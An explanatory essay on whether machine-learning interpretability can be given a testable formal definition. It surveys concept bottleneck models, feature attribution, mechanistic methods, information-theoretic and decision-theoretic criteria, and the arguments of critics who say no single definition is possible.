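# Can interpretability be defined in testable, formal terms?

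## Interpretable models and the terms used to describe them

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers want it for practical reasons, such as finding errors, steering a model's predictions, checking for unfairness and showing that a system complies with the law. They have built many methods that aim to provide it, but they have not agreed on what would count as success, and some doubt that it can be defined mathematically at all.

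A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a model might take in a photograph and output whether the object in it is an apple. Developers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting the parameters until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure does not favour functions that a person could follow. The usual training problem is to minimise the error of the function f. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that f must be "interpretable" for h. Here h is the user, which can be a person, a group or an idealised reasoner, and a model counts as interpretable only relative to a user. The paper puts "interpretable" in quotation marks because the condition's formal meaning is still an open question.

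### Why large networks are opaque

The most capable models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function.

A network can be opaque even when its parameters are public. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, which number 2.8 trillion according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Reading them would not explain why the network produces the outputs it does. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers know the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but not why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to diagnose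 failures or certify that a model is safe.

Part of the worry is that networks reach good answers in unexpected ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Image models have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. An apple model trained mostly on orchard photographs could similarly rely on leaves, and a high score on more orchard photographs would not reveal this.

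### Three responses

Researchers have responded to opacity by building models that people can read from the start, adding explanations to a finished model, or studying the model's internal parts.

Linear models and small decision trees are the oldest readable models. A linear model gives each input a weight and adds up the total. For example, it might give 2 points for round and 1 for small, and output "apple" at 3 points. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A user can work out the output of either by hand, and researchers call the degree to which this is possible simulatability. Simulatability depends heavily on the model's size and inputs. A weight on a single pixel means little to anyone, and Barbiero and colleagues note that a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined even though no person could follow it.

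Concept bottleneck models are meant to keep this readability while starting from raw pixels. A concept is a property that the user has a word for, such as "round", together with the objects it applies to. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a concept encoder computes concept values from the photograph and a task predictor then computes the answer from those values alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the terms "concept detectors" and "front-end model" for these two parts. To convert an ordinary network, developers resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a training penalty for any mismatch between those neurons and human annotations.

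The design is attractive because a user can correct the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "round" and 0.2 for "small", and the task predictor multiplies them, giving a score of 0.18 for "apple". A user who can see that the object is small sets the second value to 1, and the score rises to 0.9. Setting a variable to a chosen value and observing the result is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues stress that the intervention changes a value in the model, not the world. A swollen knee may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's value for "swelling" can improve its diagnosis even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. Interventions also mean little if the encoder's value for "small" does not match what the user means by the word.

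How developers train the two parts affects that match. They can train the task predictor on the human annotations, train it on the encoder's predictions, or train both parts together. Joint training lets the encoder adjust its version of each concept to improve the final answer. In tests by Koh and colleagues on bird photographs with 112 annotated attributes, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.0% when the parts were trained independently and 17.5% for a standard network. In their tests on knee X-rays with ten clinical variables, joint training made little difference to accuracy, and all the bottleneck models slightly outperformed the standard network.

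In the more recent *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption. When the experimenters added one concept to the caption, accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across the datasets. They took that concept from the correct class, however, so the result shows that the output responds to concepts but is weaker evidence of how well a user who did not know the answer would do. Steerling-8B, the subject of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is a language model with the same kind of design. It has about 33,000 labeled concepts and 101,000 unlabeled ones, which is a lot for anyone to read.

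Some concept-based models add a residual, a second path that carries information the concepts leave out. In the apple model, the residual might carry the texture of the skin. A residual usually improves accuracy, but the user can no longer explain the answer from the concept values alone.

The second response, feature attribution, leaves the model unchanged. An attribution method gives each part of the input a share of the credit for one particular output, often shown as a heat map over the photograph. If the map highlights the leaves and not the fruit, the user has reason to be suspicious. However, the map does not show what the model computed from the highlighted pixels.

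Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, has three main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as "round", from the network's internal activity. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first one's activity with a few active features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. Researchers check a proposed circuit by switching parts off and observing the output.

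Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Three recent papers challenge that view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately, though it offers this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with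 autoencoder features. If these results hold up, large networks are less opaque than most researchers believed in 2023, at least at the level of individual neurons.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no learned strategy to describe. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) A plausible explanation of a finished network can therefore be worthless, which is one reason to want a test.

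### Probability and information

Most of the proposed tests use a little probability theory. A conditional probability table lists the probability of an output for every combination of inputs. Here is one for an apple model with two yes-or-no concepts:

| Round | Small | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.5 |
| no | no | 0 |

C is the pair of concept values and Y is the model's output. If all four rows are equally common, Y is "apple" half the time.

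Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the output Y is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. Before anyone knows the concept values, the output is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who knows C is certain of the output in two rows of the table and has a 50% chance of guessing it in the other two. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so I(Y;C) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Knowing only whether the object is round reduces the uncertainty by about 0.19 bits.

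Conditional independence means that one thing adds no information about another once a third is known. Suppose a photographer puts every small round object on a wooden table and everything else on grass. The background alone then gives about 0.31 bits of information about the output, more than roundness does. But once we know whether the object is round and small, the background adds nothing. In symbols, I(Y;B|C) = 0, where B is the background and the bar means "given". In a concept bottleneck model, the task predictor receives only the concepts, so the same holds for the entire photograph X, and I(Y;X|C) = 0. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, rely on this condition to ignore the pixels and examine only the step from concepts to output.

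A full table can be much smaller when it lists concepts instead of pixels. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can hold up to 100 bits, so a full table for it would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰. A table for two yes-or-no concepts, which hold at most 2 bits, needs four rows.

Computing concepts from a photograph may lose information about the true answer. Let Y now stand for that answer, whether the object really is an apple. The concepts C cannot carry more information about Y than the photograph X does, so I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X). A small tomato and an apple may have the same two concept values, while the pixels around the stalk distinguish them. A residual is a way to recover the lost information.

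### Invariance and equivariance

The fullest formal proposal also borrows the idea of symmetry from mathematics and physics. A symmetry is a property that stays the same, or changes in a predictable way, when something is transformed. For example, the function f(z) = |z| drops a number's minus sign, so it gives 3 for both 3 and −3. It is invariant under a change of sign, which means that f(−z) = f(z) for every z. It is equivariant under doubling, because doubling the input always doubles the result, so f(2z) = 2f(z).

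A restaurant bill illustrates both invariance and equivariance. The total is invariant to the order of the dishes because listing them differently doesn't change it. Addition is equivariant to currency conversion because converting every price from dollars to euros and then adding gives the same total as adding in dollars and then converting. The proposed definitions of interpretability emphasize this second pattern, in which two routes lead to the same answer, with the model's computation as one route and the user's reasoning as the other.

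For the apple model, turning the fruit upside down in the photograph should not change the answer, and enlarging the fruit should raise the model's value for "size". A model can fail either condition. A single photograph in which the upside-down apple gets a different answer shows that the invariance does not hold.

### The question and the main positions

A desideratum is a quality people want in an interpretable model, such as simplicity or faithfulness, stated without a procedure for checking it. A testable criterion is a condition on a model and a named user h, with a way to measure it and a result that would show failure. The dispute is over whether "interpretable for h" can be turned into testable criteria.

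Murphy (2023) holds that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. On this view, researchers can only list desirable properties that depend on the audience and purpose. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) reply that four symmetries are enough to define interpretability and test for it. They agree with Murphy that interpretability depends on the user, but think a formula can account for this, and theirs represents the user as h. Other theorists also seek a formal definition, based on causality, computational complexity or the length of proofs.

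Some researchers propose other tests. Méloux and colleagues propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival accounts of what the network computes. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has given up ambitious reverse-engineering, and now works directly on particular safety problems and judges its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also turned towards near-term safety work, though it continues some basic research on how models work.

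## The case against a single formal definition

Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) bluntly denies that a single formal definition of interpretability is possible. It instead lists desiderata, such as compactness, which means leaving out irrelevant information. Critics of a single definition can still support formal work. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who contributed to Murphy's book, had earlier urged researchers to formalise their notions of interpretability and support them with evidence. Their paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), pointed out that research on fairness and privacy had flourished once those fields had formal criteria.

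Critics make three arguments against a single formal definition, and these do not all lead to the same conclusion. The first is that the word "interpretability" covers several properties, which can conflict. The second is that what people can understand depends on who they are and what they are doing. The third is that interpretability is usually a means to some other goal, which researchers could measure directly.

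### Several properties under one word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) surveyed the literature and concluded that the term "interpretability" was ill-defined. Papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and Lipton rejected the explanation that everyone already agreed on an unwritten definition.

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information offered after the fact, such as a heat map or a similar past case. Transparency covers several properties. A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict version, if a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if researchers understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example,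 that it will reach a unique solution.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a linear model that recognises apples in black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels is algorithmically transparent, because researchers can prove that its training will converge to a unique solution. But it is not simulatable, since a user would have to multiply and add 10,000 numbers to reproduce one answer. It is also not decomposable, because its weights apply to single pixels.

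A user can follow a decision tree with 20 levels of plain-language questions to any one answer in 20 steps, each of which makes sense. But the tree can have 2²⁰ endings, over a million, so nobody could take in the whole model. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may be two properties, one concerning the size of the model and the other the work needed for a single prediction.

Improving one property can also damage another. Developers could shorten the linear model's calculation by replacing the pixels with a few hand-engineered features, but a feature built from several statistical transformations may have no everyday meaning. Lipton cites a case in which linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability in this way. Even features with familiar names can have misleading weights. A linear model that predicts flu can give vaccination a positive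 or negative weight, depending on whether it also receives indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, but not in general for the other properties.

Human beings are hard to fit into a single definition of interpretability. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) points out that people can explain their actions although they are neither transparent nor decomposable. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can trace the computation in the doctor's brain, and the stated reasons may come from a different process than the decision did. Someone who calls human experts interpretable must therefore mean that they can give post-hoc explanations.

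Researchers in other fields add more properties. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) includes whether outsiders can query the model, whether its developers have released the parameters and code and documented the training, and whether someone else could repeat the training. The paper treats these properties as independent of whether anyone can analyse the model's computations.

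This argument works well against a single interpretability score, but it is weaker against a definition with several conditions, each with its own test. Lipton asks for something close to that, since he wants anyone who claims a model is interpretable to fix a specific definition and then show that the model meets it. But a definition with several conditions still has to deal with conflicts between the properties. If it requires every property at once, perhaps only very small models will pass. If it lets strength in one property make up for weakness in another, someone has to justify how much of one is enough to offset the other.

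### Different audiences and tasks

Rudin (2018) has doubts about a definition of interpretability but still values interpretability itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that courts and hospitals should replace opaque models with readable ones. To predict whether a defendant will reoffend, Rudin recommends a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts, which needs more than 130 factors.

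Rudin nevertheless holds that interpretability is specific to each domain and that "there can never be a single definition". An interpretable model is usually one whose form developers have restricted so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the field. For tables of data, sparsity (using few features) is often a sensible restriction, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In other domains, sparsity is not useful. For example, a radiologist would learn little from a model that used only seven pixels of an X-ray.

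This view allows for local definitions. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) adapts a formulation by Rudin and colleagues in which developers minimise the model's error subject to a set of constraints. Experts in each industry choose the constraints, and a model counts as interpretable there only if it satisfies all of them. An insurer might require, for example, that the premium never falls as the number of past claims rises. Anyone can check such a condition, but it would make no sense for a model that labels photographs. The experts also cannot use the mathematics to decide which constraints to choose.

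People in the same field also need different explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a clinician at a bedside, who must understand an explanation quickly, and a scientist studying a large biological dataset, who may have hours or days. Someone refused a loan wants the reason for that decision, while someone checking for bias wants the general pattern. Domain experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller one that is more opaque to them, and a hospital ethicist may care about neither. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses to test, not as findings.

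They propose evaluating interpretability at three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and tests whether the explanations help as much as another person's would. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as the number of features in the model.

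The formal proxy takes the least work of these, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think it should be trusted only after experiments have linked it to human understanding. They also doubt that the usual proxies allow fair comparisons. A prototype, which is a stored typical example, can contain far more information than a feature, so it is unclear how to compare a model that uses few prototypes with one that uses few features. They suggest building a large table of real tasks and methods, recording how well each method serves each task, and searching the results for the factors that matter. A formal definition would come at the end of this process, which would take a lot of work because every entry in the table needs its own study.

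Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, finds a precedent in the philosophy of science, where philosophers spent decades looking for one correct model of explanation. Some thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from laws, while others emphasised causes or the unification of many facts under a few principles. Later philosophers turned to pragmatic theories, in which a good explanation depends on the context. Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best model of explanation that is independent of context. The precedent is suggestive, but philosophers' failure to find such a model does not prove that none exists.

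It also leaves open whether the context could be part of the definition, as the user h is for Barbiero and colleagues. Including h is a fair answer to the objection that a single formula must ignore the audience. But they take as given a description of what h can reason about, and a lot depends on that description. If time pressure matters as much as Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect, the same clinician may count as a different user at the bedside than at a desk.

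### Interpretability as a means to an end

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether interpretability is the right target at all. Krishnan begins by arguing that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a particular technical feature captures it. This is a problem for anyone proposing a formal definition, because a mathematician can prove that a model satisfies a condition but not that the condition amounts to interpretability.

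Krishnan then argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it does not discriminate, which an account of the model's workings may not provide. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, reports Krishnan's comparison with a person who, asked to defend an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. That description might be accurate without giving a reason for the answer. Other methods could meet the need more directly. A lender worried about discrimination can compare the model's decisions on similar applicants from different groups without opening the model. Krishnan concludes that researchers should, where possible, discuss the goals themselves, but does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

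Krishnan is right that the goal should come first, but the history of COMPAS shows that some goals require knowing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool's outputs with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use it. The outputs are enough to test whether different groups receive similar scores, but testing whether the tool uses race in its calculation requires knowing what the calculation is.

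Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to evaluation in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done, such as fixing a fault or overriding a prediction. They grade actionability on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and *validation* is how good their evidence is that the action works. A paper that says its results "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Some methods for editing facts in a language model score high on both, because their developers based them on findings about where the model stores facts and then measured the edits.

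Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model a little further. They cite a benchmark on which those alternatives often steered language models better. A method can therefore describe a model correctly and still fail this test because something simpler achieves the same result.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have made a similar turn and rely on proxy tasks. These are measurable stand-ins for practical problems, and they let researchers see quickly whether a method is helping. Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded proxies stand in for human understanding instead, so a method could succeed on one kind of proxy and fail on the other.

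Some researchers dislike the emphasis on practical results. David Bau, in an essay that Orgad and colleagues discuss, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work should continue and say only that the field would have more impact if it also tracked what its findings enable. On that reading, actionability is a standard for the field as a whole, and a model or an explanation could be interpretable without meeting it.

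### Computing the value of an explanation

Jessica Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that these proposals are on the right track but too loose. One example is the task of detecting whether developers trained a model on toxic text. This could mean many different things, depending on what the auditor sees, how the experimenters score the answers and how common toxic training is. If the auditors do poorly, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the task was a bad test of it.

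Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, respond by formalising the task instead of the model. They specify the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, the signals the user sees before acting, the actions open to the user, and a scoring rule for every combination of action and state. They then estimate from data how the signals relate to the states.

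One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one scores 0.5 either way. Suppose there are 100 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, and that their scans fall into three groups:

| Scan | Patients | With the disease | Total score if all have a biopsy | Total score if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow with a ragged edge | 30 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
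| Shadow with a smooth edge | 30 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| No shadow | 40 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

A doctor who knows only the prior has to treat all the patients alike. Biopsies for everyone would score 40 in total and biopsies for no one would score 50, so the best possible average is 0.50. This is the baseline, R₀. A doctor who makes perfect use of the scans takes the better option in each row, for a total of 27 + 15 + 20 = 62 and an average of 0.62. In general, the best average score with a signal V is

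R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a,s) | V]],

where u(a,s) is the score for action a in state s. The inner part finds the best action for each value of the signal, and the outer part averages over the signals. The value of the information in the scans X is R(X) − R₀ = 0.12.

Suppose an AI model estimates each patient's risk from the scan, and an attribution method produces a heat map that highlights any shadow. Someone who saw only the heat map could pick out the 60 patients with a shadow, 36 of whom have the disease. Performing biopsies on only those 60 would score 36 + 20 = 56, so the map alone is worth 0.06, half as much as the scans.

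However, the map has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has the scans. The reasoner could work out from the scan what the map would highlight, so seeing the map does not change the probability of disease or the best action. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation computed only from the inputs and the prediction. The best score with the scans, 0.62, is therefore an upper limit for every doctor with every such explanation.

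An explanation can still help people, because they do not use all the information in what they see. Suppose doctors without the map order a biopsy for every patient with a shadow. They score 0.56, which leaves at most 0.06 to gain. The map marks only shadows they have already found, so it can help only by drawing their attention to the edges. If doctors with the map scored 0.58 in a randomised trial, Guo and colleagues would call the difference of 0.02, a third of the possible gain, the map's behavioural value.

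Using real hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated the information's value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They compared four types of explanation, all of which conveyed much less about the disease than the patients' full data did. Showing a similar past patient conveyed more than two popular attribution methods did. None of the explanations added much information to diagnostic decisions derived from radiologists' reports.

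They also tried the toxic-text audit. They trained two language models, one with toxic comments and one without, and showed an auditor the most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Three features contained nearly all the useful information. Yet the auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five, far less than was possible. The auditor seems to have limited the accuracy, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so the result may not apply to human auditors.

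Under this framework, explanations of this kind have no value for an idealised reasoner with unlimited ability to process the inputs. They have value only for users whose ability is limited, so a formal definition of interpretability that is meant to track usefulness has to describe those limits.

The upper limit also assumes that an explanation adds no information beyond the input and the prediction, which may be false in audits. A heat map of a scan gives a perfect reasoner no new information about the patient. But an auditor may want to learn about the model itself, such as how its developers trained it, and a readout of its internal activity could reveal something that the input and the prediction do not. A limit calculated from the input and the prediction alone would then be too low.

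### Goals that are hard to score

Decision theory needs a scoring rule and a state whose true value evaluators can find out. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, however, that people want explanations precisely when they cannot fully specify the problem. Postal sorting machines need no explanation, because the task is well understood and mistakes are rare or do little harm. But engineers cannot list every way a complex system might fail, and a lender may not be able to write down everything that fairness requires. Lipton similarly says that interpretations serve objectives that are important but difficult to model formally.

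Guo and colleagues have a partial answer. When evaluators are unsure which scoring rule is right, they can repeat the calculation over a class of rules and look at the worst case. This helps if people disagree about how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. It does not help with dangers nobody has thought of, or with data that do not match how people will use the model.

Lipton gives an example of the second problem, in which a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others. The prediction was accurate for those records because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. An evaluation based on the old records would have counted the rule as correct, but a doctor who could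 read the model might have noticed it and objected.

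## The complaint that current definitions cannot be tested

Critics of a single definition mostly accept that interpretability is an informal notion. Barbiero and colleagues think this informality has left the whole field "ill-posed". They use the word more loosely than mathematicians do, for a problem whose terms nobody has defined. Developers who must minimise a model's error while keeping it "interpretable" cannot tell whether a given model is interpretable or which kinds of model to consider.

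The complaint is that existing definitions of interpretability provide no formal way to check whether a finished model is interpretable and no rules for building one that is. A definition can provide one of these without the other. If we define a good apple as one that most people enjoy eating, we can identify good apples with a tasting, but the definition doesn't include a way to grow them.

Barbiero and colleagues have changed which of these complaints they emphasize. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (August 2025), they called the field ill-posed because researchers had not agreed on a formal definition and nobody could turn the existing definitions directly into design principles. They conceded that logicians have mathematical definitions of interpretability, but objected that these rest on substantial assumptions and have not guided work on AI. The first version of *Actionable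 Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (19 January 2026) focused on the lack of rules for building models and drawing inferences from them. The June 2026 version put testing first and added to the abstract the claim that the paper's framework can verify compliance with safety standards and regulations.

This shift affects what would count as a reply. The complaint about design concerns what earlier definitions have led to, so a reply would have to point to a method derived from one of them. A single sound experiment based on one of those definitions counts against the complaint about testing, because that complaint is about what the definitions allow.

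### What a testable criterion needs

A testable criterion needs a condition, a named user, a measurement and a result that would refute the claim. The claim that the linear apple model, which gives points for round and small, is "easy to understand" has only a vague condition. A testable version would be that a fruit packer who knows the points can correctly predict the model's answer in at least 95 of 100 new cases, taking under ten seconds for each. The condition is correct prediction, which the experimenter can measure with a tally and a clock. A score of 94 would refute the claim. The threshold is arbitrary, but the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the result.

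Naming the user prevents developers from testing a model on themselves and reporting that people understand it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) argues that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation helps lay users. Barbiero and colleagues allow the user h to be another AI system. That is legitimate, but a test on an AI system would not support a claim about fruit packers.

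*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and connects each requirement to a use. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong, and developers need such claims to repair a known fault. A reproducible finding holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar kinds of input, and can be used to detect bad reasoning behind a plausible output. A predictive finding identifies which inputs the model will fail on before anyone has seen those failures.

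One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that a particular neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron's activity then fits "doctor" and "male" equally well. If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", its role in choosing the masculine form is not evidence of bias. Sentences from the training data cannot show which concept the neuron represents, but sentences about female doctors or male plumbers could.

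Lee and colleagues think many current claims about the insides of networks do not meet their standard. Changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. Sometimes several features seem to influence the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to decide which is the real cause. Lee and colleagues cite one case in which researchers used chat-formatted data to find a feature connected with refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

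Researchers can test claims about parts of a model without first defining interpretability. For example, whether a neuron represents "doctor" is a well-posed question once someone specifies which sentences should activate it. The objection that a claim is ill-posed is therefore more plausible for the claim that a whole model is interpretable than for interpretability research in general.

### How a claim can fail

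In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues describe three ways in which a claim about interpretability can turn out to be false:

- **Analytical.** The claim is that a model satisfies a formal condition, such as that its answer depends only on its values for "round" and "small". Two photographs with the same values and different answers would refute it.
- **Empirical.** The claim is that models satisfying some condition cannot perform a certain task. One model that does both refutes it. For example, the knee X-ray results of Koh and colleagues count against the claim that a concept bottleneck must reduce accuracy.
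- **Epistemic.** The claim is that a person can correctly predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs, or intervene on it correctly. A user study can refute this.

Barbiero and colleagues hold that how interpretable a model is becomes an objective property of the model once someone has fixed the premises about the user, such as which concepts the user has and how complicated a rule the user can follow. Researchers can then check that property by mathematics or measurement, without a user study. Barbiero and colleagues reserve user studies for epistemic questions, which depend on the user, including which premises to choose and how developers should present the model's behaviour.

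Under this division, a model could pass every formal check for fruit packers even though the packers cannot predict its answers. The model would still be interpretable by the formal definition, relative to the stated premises, and the mistake would be assuming that those premises describe fruit packers. Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different but equally consistent geometry. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limits of analytical tests. Measurements can refute the claim that a geometry describes physical space, but not the geometry itself. Similarly, an analytical test can show that a model violates a condition, but not that the condition captures human understanding. To test that, researchers need people to try to predict or control the model, which is the kind of evidence several informal definitions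 already require.

### Predicting the result

One of those definitions comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. They call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They also tested it in a pilot study, in which participants had to assign a new image to one of several groups. Participants saw either all the images in each group, a few prototypes, prototypes together with "criticisms" (examples that the prototypes represent badly), or a small random selection. Kim and colleagues measured correctness by accuracy and efficiency by minutes per question.

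This definition therefore had a condition and a measurement from the start. The study had only three participants, with 21 questions each. The definition does not specify who the user is or how accurate and quick the predictions must be, so no score would have shown that a method was uninterpretable. The experimenters could only compare one way of presenting the images with another.

The definition did not determine what Kim and colleagues built either. Their algorithm picks prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the full data, then picks criticisms from the places where the two distributions differ most. The idea came from research in cognitive science, which suggests that people reason from examples and tend to overgeneralise. Someone starting from the definition alone could just as well have built a short list of rules.

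### Simulating the process

Barbiero and colleagues attribute a more demanding definition to Biran and Cotton (2017) and to *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), under which a system is interpretable if a person can internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process. The attribution to Murdoch and colleagues is inaccurate, because they use those words to define simulatability, one of several properties they say can make a model easier to understand. They call simulatability a very strong constraint that usually suits only models with few features and simple relationships. They define interpretable machine learning much more broadly, as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, where knowledge is "relevant" if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

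Murdoch and colleagues illustrate simulatability with a model that estimates the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with an irregular heartbeat. Its developers used records of 12,586 patients, but the model is a list of seven rules, which the user reads from the top until one applies. It estimates a risk of 58.9% for a patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and 8.7% for a 75-year-old with none of the listed conditions, who reaches the last rule.

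An experimenter can easily check whether a nurse with this list gets the right percentages. It is harder to check that the nurse is simulating the process, because the nurse could predict many outputs with a different rule that usually agrees with the model. It would help to ask which rule decided the case and what the model would predict if the 75-year-old were 65. The correct answer to the second question is 4.6%, because the model has a separate rule for patients aged 70 or under. Even with these questions, the definition doesn't specify how many cases a user must get right to show that they can simulate the "entire" process.

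Some researchers avoid user studies by restricting the model's form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, limits the depth of decision trees so that they are simulatable. Developers can build to this limit and anyone can check it, so it provides both things that Barbiero and colleagues find missing. But the limit is not tested with users, so it is a formal proxy and has the weakness that Doshi-Velez and Kim identified.

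### Understanding the cause

Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition, under which a model is more interpretable the better an observer can understand what caused its decision. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) credits nearly the same definition to both works. Barbiero and colleagues group Miller with Kim and colleagues under the idea that users should be able to predict the results and their cause. This grouping hides the difference between predicting a result and understanding its cause. A packer could learn to predict the apple model's answers from hundreds of examples without knowing why it gives any of them.

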